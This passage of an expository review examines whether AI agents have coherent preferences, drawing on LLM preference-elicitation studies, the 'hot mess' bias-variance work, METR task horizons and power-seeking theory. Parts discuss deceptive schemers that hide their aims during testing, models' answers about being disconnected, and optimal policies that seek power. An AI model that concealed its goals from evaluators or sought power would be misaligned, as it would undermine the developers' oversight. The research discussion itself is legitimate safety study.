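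None of this requires the agent to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which shows that consistent choices can be represented by beliefs and a utility function, without implying that the beliefs are true. Their theorem shows that the policy contains accurate information about the world, but not that the agent uses it to plan or has consistent preferences. In their setting, the agent is given its goals, so a competent robot taking orders from the fruit shopper will carry out each of his swaps efficiently and bring him back to the apple he started with.

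### The limits of small worlds

These experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces coherent agents. In the ten-state worlds, Xu and Rivera calculated the best policies directly, so half of their policies were optimal by construction and none had gone through training. Thornley, Cullen and their colleagues chose the preferences they wanted and designed a reward to produce them. To estimate a prior over trained agents, researchers would need to train many agents on ordinary tasks and record their choices in situations where the training did not determine what to choose.

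A small world would limit what even that experiment could show. The researcher lists every state in advance, which settles what counts as an outcome and lets them calculate the best policy. An agent in a 5 × 5 grid can't discover an option that nobody listed, write a successor with different preferences, or meet a trader who has noticed a cycle in its choices. According to the exploitation arguments, these are the situations in which coherence will matter.

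Reward and competence are also simpler in small worlds. An agent that learns to collect coins in 976 grids has already seen most kinds of choice in the test, so its consistency there may come from practice rather than a general goal. A language model faces a much wider range of choices, and no one can list the states of its world or calculate its best policy. But researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes described in words.

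## Stated preferences of large language models

Researchers elicit a language model's preferences by describing two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asking which state of the world it would prefer. The model has to reply with one letter. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used 500 outcomes, including a gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth.

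A model may answer the same question differently each time, because it samples each word from a probability distribution. Its answer may also depend on which outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most questions ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in value.

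They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. In this kind of model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and every choice compares two fresh random draws. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If a horse has an average utility of 0.8, a kayak has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick the horse about 73% of the time. This resembles the earlier error model, in which an agent reverses each preference with probability e, except that errors are now more common when two outcomes are close in value.

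### What *Utility Engineering* measured

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

They measured how decisively each model chose, as a proxy for completeness, and found that more capable models were more decisive. This is a loose proxy, because an agent that is indifferent between two options can have complete preferences without choosing decisively.

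To test transitivity, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. This probability fell steeply as capability increased, to below 1% for the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would give 25%. In the earlier error model, a 1% cycle rate corresponds to an error rate of about 1%, compared with roughly 11% for the female cichlids. However, 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a 1% rate would leave around 200,000 cycles for a trader to look for.

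To test the expected-utility property, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The average error was smaller in more capable models. The same trend appeared when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates. In that test, the correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68.

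A falling error is better evidence for expected utility than a low cycle rate, because the utilities of the prizes came from choices without lotteries. But it doesn't establish the independence axiom. Any chooser that ranks a gamble between its best and worst prizes will have a limited error, even if it ignores the exact probabilities.

In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Random answers would do so 10% of the time if there were ten options.

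Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activations, with greater accuracy in larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about the ranking. To show that the activations also contain a represented goal, in the sense used earlier, researchers would have to alter that information and see the model's actions change to match.

One result points away from coherence. Given choices between $1,000 now and other sums later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people often do, and larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones. If a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of its face value, an agent prefers $1,000 today to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it now. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months (worth about $107 now) to $1,000 in 12 months (about $77), so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year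 later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000.

### What a good fit leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with the 50% expected if the models answered at random. In three of the four domains, the outcomes included a count of lives saved, so the models could have made many of the choices simply by preferring the larger number. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for policy proposals, which had no such number.

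Even a crude ranking can produce figures like these. Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into ten equal grades, from worst to best. It always picks the outcome with the higher grade, and chooses at random when two outcomes share a grade. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all share a grade, so about 0.24% of sets of three would be cyclic. A fitted utility function could predict about 95% of the model's choices between random pairs. With only five grades, the figures would be just under 1% and 90%. Low cycle rates and accurate fits are therefore weak evidence about how a model chooses between outcomes of similar value, where its preferences are most likely to be inconsistent.

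Transitive answers may not express preferences. Someone who knows the populations of 50 cities can rank them by size without a cycle, whether or not she cares about cities. A model that has learned which events people call good could rank outcomes the same way. This would also help explain why cycles become rarer as MMLU scores rise, since MMLU largely tests knowledge.

A single utility function may also be an average of several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. They tested the answers for strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that the jays and honeybees violated. For almost every model and task, the violations were larger than one ranking with identically distributed noise could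 explain. Violations remained even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order of the options fixed.

This result does not quite rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while y and z have averages of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The fitted model then predicts that the language model will pick x over y 60% of the time, y over z nearly always, and x over z only 69% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the average utilities form a single ranking.

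But no choice of variances can make the majority preferences form a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. The model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues instead proposed that the model picks one of several rankings at random and applies it with some noise. Several rankings often predicted new choices better than one. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. The number for Gemma 4 31B was about three for jokes, so a model can have one ranking in one domain and several in another.

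Chawla and colleagues attribute the mixture of rankings to the many writers and annotators whose values shaped the models. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. Some rankings may reflect partial knowledge or different ways of guessing. The highest counts are also uncertain, because the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

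Results also depend on how much inconsistency a test allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for choices among seven moral principles. The weaker one requires a model to pick the higher-ranked principle at least half the time, and the stricter one at least 90% of the time. A model that follows its ranking 51% of the time meets the weaker standard, but its answers are hardly more predictable than coin tosses. If each of the 21 pairs were decided by a single coin toss, the answers would fit some ranking about once in 416 tries.

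### Order, wording and persona

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompts altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the labels, and put the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. But the utilities are averages over both orders of the options, so the checks would not detect a model that often picks whichever option comes first.

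When two options are close in value, some models always pick whichever is labelled A. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they found that treating such answers as 50–50 made the utility functions fit much better.

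This explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't distinguish indifference from having no preference. The small-bonus test could distinguish them. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,001 over the car in either position. If it still picks whichever option is labeled A, a trader could offer to swap the car for the money and back again, charging a dollar each time and always listing the swap first.

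Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count this kind of behaviour as incoherence. They gave 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of questions or work tasks, and the model had to choose one and start on it. Between two equally attractive work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first more than 99% of the time and Opus 4.6 only about 55%, while Sonnet 4.5 would pick the second about 98% of the time. Models that reasoned before answering were generally much less biased towards one position.

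On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.13). On the work tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from models no longer favouring a position, rather than ranking the options more consistently.

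*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), by Buchanan and Foster, reports a similar pattern in economic choices. The models largely passed tests of six conditions, including completeness, transitivity and continuity, but position bias affected choices between nearly identical options. Gemma 4 scored zero on reflexivity, the requirement that an option be at least as good as itself. Wang and colleagues add that all the models in that study were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. Risk aversion is compatible with expected utility, since a utility function can give each extra dollar less value than the last.

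Personas change a model's stated preferences more than wording does. Mazeika and colleagues asked one model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites other work in which persona prompts substantially changed models' stated preferences. A utility function fitted to a model's default answers therefore describes the model under only one kind of prompt. To predict its choices in a deployed system, we would also need to know how the system's instructions change its persona.

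### Budgets and diagnoses

Another test infers preferences from how a model spends a budget. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, applied the generalised axiom of revealed preference to 25 spending decisions by GPT in each domain. It used the critical cost efficiency index, the same kind of score as in the experiment with Dutch households. Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks.

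As in the Dutch experiment, a very simple rule can produce a perfect score of 1. A model that always spends half its budget on each good gets this score because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities, even though the model only has to do simple division. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate the axiom, if a chosen basket costs exactly as much as another available one.

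Later studies put newer models in more complicated situations, but their scores are not comparable with the budget index. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models minimise expected loss in medical diagnosis. A model first estimated the probability that a patient was ill. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed illness, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. The researchers then found the relative losses from false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best explained its decisions.

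For example, suppose an agent assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a missed illness and 0.5 to deferring. If the probability of illness is 30%, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 1.2, so the agent should defer. Yamin and colleagues counted how often each model made the decision implied by its losses.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
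|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Random decisions would match about a third of the time, so the fitted costs explain the decisions much better than chance. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reported costs that predicted its decisions worse than chance. Some of the consistency in the third column is easy to achieve, though, because several models almost always deferred in some medical domains. A low deferral cost explains those decisions whatever probabilities the model assigns.

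The last column shows that models applied a cost function more consistently when their own probability estimate was in the prompt. But the fitted costs also changed, and the models became less likely to defer. A coherent agent should not weigh errors differently because it is shown its own estimate. Yamin and colleagues' results therefore suggest that models can be consistent within one format but have different preferences in another.

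### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) compares models' preferences with their later behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on the models' task performance.

Zhou and Ackerman ran a more controlled test. They asked each model to produce an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure, or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. For each task, they compared the model's work for an outcome it had ranked high with its work for one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake.

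Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of non-tied comparisons, and the confidence interval included 50%. Larger differences in utility had no detectable effect either. Work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% against work done from the same prompt without the appeal, so the models could do better work on these tasks and the judges could recognise it.

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund the outcome. But they did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the stakes entirely. Training to refuse harmful requests could explain this. The experiment shows that offering outcomes the models ranked higher did not lead them to write better. It did not test whether a model would act to bring about its preferred outcome if it controlled the result.

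The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had a little more control, since each had to start the task it chose. Wang and colleagues contrast this design with *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. They object that a decision about an imaginary trolley is still an answer to a hypothetical question. Most models in their experiment chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. But each trial involved only one choice, so the experiment could not show whether a model would pursue the same preference over many steps.

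Games let researchers compare stated preferences with choices that affect other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their moves in the final round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Failures of planning can't explain this gap, because models have no later moves to plan for in the final round. The way researchers ask about preferences may explain some gaps of this kind. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the difference between stated and revealed preferences.

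### Human text and training for consistency

Models could have learned consistent answers from the people who wrote their training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is a cause. The simulated politicians support this idea, because the model produced different preferences for Sanders and Trump without separate training for each, so it could draw on what people had written about them. It could produce its default preferences similarly, by predicting what a helpful assistant would choose.

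Invented goods are a useful test because human text contains no established opinion of them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one-to-one. Some prompts reported that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. That choice is not evidence that people prefer Tanas as a currency, because 28 of either is worth more than 26. ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B still tended to copy the reported choices. A model that imitates people may therefore look consistent when its sources agree, even if it has no stable ranking of its own.

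Some preferences are hard to trace to human text or to the developers' aims. Wang and colleagues found that models preferred questions resembling the topics they wrote about when left free to choose. The researchers doubt that training objectives explain this. But they tested only models that had already gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to act as an assistant, so they could not tell which preferences came from the original text and which from post-training.

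Training can also teach a model a ranking directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 preference questions, using the votes of simulated citizens as the correct answers. On new questions, the model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. *Revealed Rationality* proposes including measures of coherence in the training objective, so that a model's choices become more consistent without anyone labelling the right answers. A developer who did this would have good reason to expect high coherence scores on similar choices, but those scores would not be evidence that coherence emerges from ordinary training.

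## Errors over repeated runs, and expert rankings of coherence

Asking a model which outcome it prefers tests whether its answers fit a ranking, but not whether it behaves consistently while working on a task. To study behaviour more directly, researchers have asked experts how coherent various animals, machines, people and organisations seem, and have given models the same task many times to see whether they make the same errors each time.

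Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, collected expert opinions to test his "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He had noticed that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans, and that when language models misbehave, they almost never seem to be pursuing some other clear goal.

### Sixty entities in order

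Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one who had helped draw up the list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

The six who ranked coherence had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

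Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and plotted intelligence against coherence. He gives no correlation coefficients, but among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The judges considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Comparisons between categories are less reliable than those within them, because at least one judge ranked every organisation as more intelligent than any individual human, reasoning that organisations are made of humans.

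The judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they interpreted the question differently. In a later online discussion, one commenter suggested that the questions about utility functions and goals make people think of an entity with one specific goal, which makes a thermostat seem more coherent than Google. But a utility function can have any number of terms, so a company that always trades profit against market share and staff morale at the same rates is as coherent as the thermostat. The rankings may therefore partly measure how simple an entity's goals look. Sohl-Dickstein similarly suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

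He calls the survey a pilot experiment. It is reasonable evidence of how a small group of similar experts use the word "coherent", but nobody checked whether any of the 60 entities had cyclic preferences. The entities were also the ones four people happened to think of, so we can't use them to estimate what share of possible minds are coherent.

Even if the rankings are accurate, less coherent agents may be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability rises from 8 to 40. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected on similar grounds that the post's reassuring conclusion relies on a false premise, that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if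 it also plans more coherently. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, would rather ask how much influence a system has on its environment.

### Bias, variance and the variance share

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and compared its answers with a known target. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. When we measure error as squared distance,

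error = bias² + variance.

The variance share is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary from run to run but their average is exactly right.

For example, suppose two models each write a program many times, and the program has to pass ten tests. We record 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the target is 1 on every test.

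| Model | What it fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The same test in every run | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | Each test in a random 10% of runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

In this setting, the variance share is the probability that the model passes the test when we rerun it on a randomly chosen failure. After a failure, the first model never passes on a rerun, and the second passes nine times out of ten.

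For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities. The error in a run is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose there are two answers. One model always assigns the correct one a probability of 0.3, and another alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an average error of 1.20. The first model's error is all bias. For the second, we take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each answer and rescale the results to add up to one, which gives 50–50. The bias is therefore −log 0.5 = 0.69, and the variance is the remaining 0.51, or 42% of the error.

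### Longer reasoning

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), questions about AI safety such as how a model feels about being disconnected, and SWE-bench, which uses unit tests to check a model's repairs to real software. They ran each model on each question or task at least 30 times. On MMLU and GPQA, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity to those examples.

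The variance share was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions a model took. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had almost the same variance share at every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

Open-ended safety questions had no single correct answer, so the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how scattered the lists were. The scatter also generally increased with reasoning length. In one of the most variable multiple-choice examples, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

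Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was about the same in both. This controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could make any of several plausible. Answers from the longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

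When the researchers instead raised a model's reasoning budget, it answered more accurately, and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to find and correct mistakes.

Averaging several attempts reduced variance's share of the error much more. If a model has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, variance makes up 75% of its error. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and its share to 23%. The researchers confirmed with o4-mini on GPQA that variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stays the same. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

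One commenter argued that the result on length is obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect consistent misalignment to increase as well. But the bias term includes every repeated mistake, whatever its cause. A model could apply the same misconception to harder questions on every run, which would lower the variance share.

The result also depends on the quality of the tests. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If a test rejects every correct solution, even a perfect model will fail it in every run, which adds bias and lowers the variance share.

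### Larger models and an imitated optimiser

The results for model size are less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. The variance share of their error fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, with a noisy trend. Bias fell about as fast with size there as it did on easier questions, while variance fell more slowly.

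The total error can fall while variance's share of it rises. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has a bias² of 0.03 and a variance of 0.05. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.08, but variance's share rises from 25% to 63%, even though the variance of the answers has halved.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to write the optimiser's next step as a string of digits. The researchers then ran each transformer for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its prediction at each step to set its next position.

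Larger transformers came closer to the bottom, and increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

However, the researchers always took the most likely next digit, so a transformer restarted from the same point would follow the same path. The variance in this experiment therefore seems to come from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. The transformers also learned by copying individual steps, with no reward for reaching the bottom, so they had little training in recovering from their own mistakes.

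RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, adds that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability. A model that stalls halfway down the bowl isn't optimizing for some other point, so he thinks the experiment is almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that measured trends in models' losses have often extrapolated from toy systems to highly capable ones, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. But that record is about total loss, so it leaves open whether the split between bias and variance also extrapolates.

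They also disagree about what the results on model size show. RobertM says the variance share fell or stayed the same in most experiments as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein answers that it rose clearly in two of three settings, but those two are his survey of acquaintances and the imitated optimiser. The results for actual language models were mixed, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship inconsistent.

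### What the measure leaves out

The variance share is quite different from coherence in the sense of fitting one consistent set of preferences. The fruit shopper's preferences are cyclic, but he makes the same trades every time. If we score him on how much money he keeps, all of his error is bias and his variance share is zero. An agent that follows a perfect ranking but slips at random on 5% of its choices comes much closer to having consistent preferences, yet its variance share, measured against that ranking, is 95%.

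RobertM objects that *The Hot Mess of AI* switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. One author agreed in a comment that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of its error is variance, yet it almost always achieves its goal. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that variance can make up most of a tiny error, but thinks this model would be much safer than one with a large bias, because when it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would at least differ from one run to the next.

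That is an advantage if harm requires many copies of a model to work towards the same unwanted result. It is less reassuring about a single long run, because a model might pick a different wrong goal at the start of each run and pursue it to the end. Its variance share would be high, although each run would be consistent. This is worth checking, given the earlier evidence that a mixture of several rankings fits some models' stated preferences better than a single ranking does. A commenter who defended the paper thinks such a model would be unstable, because it might lose track of what it was doing and pick a new goal partway through. Hägele and colleagues did not measure consistency within a run, so their results can't settle this.

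The measure also depends on the situations tested. RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, which only pretend to share their developers' aims. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is true once the schemer acts on its own aims, but in tests where it behaves perfectly apart from a few random slips, variance would account for a large share of its error.

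In some tasks, variation is part of good performance. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so an evaluator who treated one move as correct would record a lot of variance. Multiple-choice exams and unit tests mostly avoid this problem, but open-ended tasks such as writing fiction do not.

Prompts can also shift the balance between bias and variance. *From drift to hot mess failures* describes a loose prompt that lets a model fall back on generic behaviour. The model's answers may then be more stable across runs but wrong in the same way each time, so variance falls and bias rises.

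A high variance share can also have several causes. A coding agent may forget the user's original instruction after thousands of words of work, fail to look up a fact it needs, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Repeating the instruction just before the agent decides should correct the forgetting, and prompting it to ask for more information should correct the failure to look things up. The variance share combines all three causes, so a developer can learn little from it about which remedy to try.

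Hägele and colleagues also expect a high variance share on theoretical grounds, because systems that optimise a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems. This counting argument has the same weakness as the ones used for choice functions. RobertM quotes a reply by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, pointing out that systems producing grammatical English also have measure zero, yet developers build them. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says the point is that developers have to work hard for any interesting property. But that applies as much to giving a system the right goal as to making it optimise reliably, so we can't use the argument to predict which of the two training will achieve first.

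Finally, developers may train a model on the wrong objective. A model that learned this objective perfectly would fail in the same way every time, so none of its error would come from variance. Hägele and colleagues don't think their tasks had this problem to any meaningful extent. They worry that where it does exist, it could cause most of the error as models improve, and they conclude that research on badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

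### Task horizons

Measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete seem to support the opposite conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. One commenter on RobertM's post found it ridiculous to suggest that agents might become less coherent as they grow more capable, when the whole industry is trying to raise its scores on METR's benchmark.

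*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. In June, METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. Horizons have therefore grown by a large amount since early 2025, but the exact increase for the most capable models is unknown.

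An agent completing a task that takes a person 16 hours must usually remember its goal, make later steps fit earlier ones, and recover from mistakes. Longer horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can pursue an assigned goal consistently within a run, but they don't show that an agent's preferences are consistent across tasks.

The horizon and the variance share can rise together. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal slip in every minute of work. That chance is about 1.1% for a model with a one-hour horizon and about 0.07% for one with a 16-hour horizon, so on a one-hour task the first model fails 50% of the time and the second 4%. Since all the failures are random, the variance share equals the chance that a rerun succeeds, which is 50% for the first model and 96% for the second. The share almost doubles because the second model fails less often, even though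 both models make the same kind of error.

Random slips at a constant rate can't explain Hägele and colleagues' finding that the share rises with task length, though. In this example, the second model's share would fall from 96% on a one-hour task to 50% on a 16-hour task. A more likely explanation is that failures on short tasks are mostly ones the model repeats every time, such as those caused by gaps in its knowledge, while longer tasks add failures that occur only on some runs.

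Sohl-Dickstein argues that the companies' incentives lead them to work hard on reducing their models' total error, but not to put meaningful effort into changing how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. Success on long tasks may therefore keep improving whether variance's share of the error rises or falls. The frontier models in his study came out in the first half of 2025, so its results don't show how the systems with the longest horizons fail.

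Researchers could investigate those failures by restarting a failed run from several points. If the agent had settled on a wrong goal early, most continuations from later points should head towards the same wrong result. If it had only made a random slip, continuations from just before the slip should usually succeed.

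## Predicting what an advanced agent will do

Even if an agent were perfectly coherent, we couldn't predict much about it without knowing its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each act over the other. If the agent can also care about which act it performs, every available act is the single best one for infinitely many sets of desires, so knowing only that the agent is coherent doesn't rule out any of them.

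Coherence helps us predict later choices from earlier ones. If a coherent stranger takes an apple over a pear and a pear over a quince, we can expect her to take an apple over a quince. But to predict her first choice, we need a second prior over her possible goals.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second to a choice among B, C and D. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we treat its utilities for the four outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best. A coherent agent takes the first door only if A is the best, so it takes the second with probability 3/4.

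Now suppose the agent is coherent with probability c, and otherwise picks a door at random. The probability that it takes the second door is

c × 3/4 + (1 − c) × 1/2 = 1/2 + c/4.

If c is 50%, the forecast that the agent takes the second door is 62.5%. Even going from certainty that the agent is incoherent to certainty that it is coherent raises the forecast only from 50% to 75%. We also learn little about the agent's coherence from its choice of door. If c starts at 50% and the agent takes the second door, c rises only to 60%.

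With 99 outcomes behind the second door instead of three, a coherent agent takes it 99% of the time, and an agent with a c of 50% takes it about 75% of the time. These figures depend on the 99 outcomes differing in ways the agent cares about. If B, C and D are almost identical rooms, the agent will probably value them almost equally. Suppose the four utilities come from the same bell curve, A's is independent of the rest, and the other three have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. A coherent agent then takes the second door only 58% of the time. A simplicity prior over goals would give a different figure, depending on the language used to describe the goals.

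### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, extends this reasoning to agents that act over time in a Markov decision process. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average value an optimal agent could get from there, given a prior over reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power should cover only what the agent can still affect. The fraction in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards in the two-door example are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, the first door has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the second has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of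 three draws.

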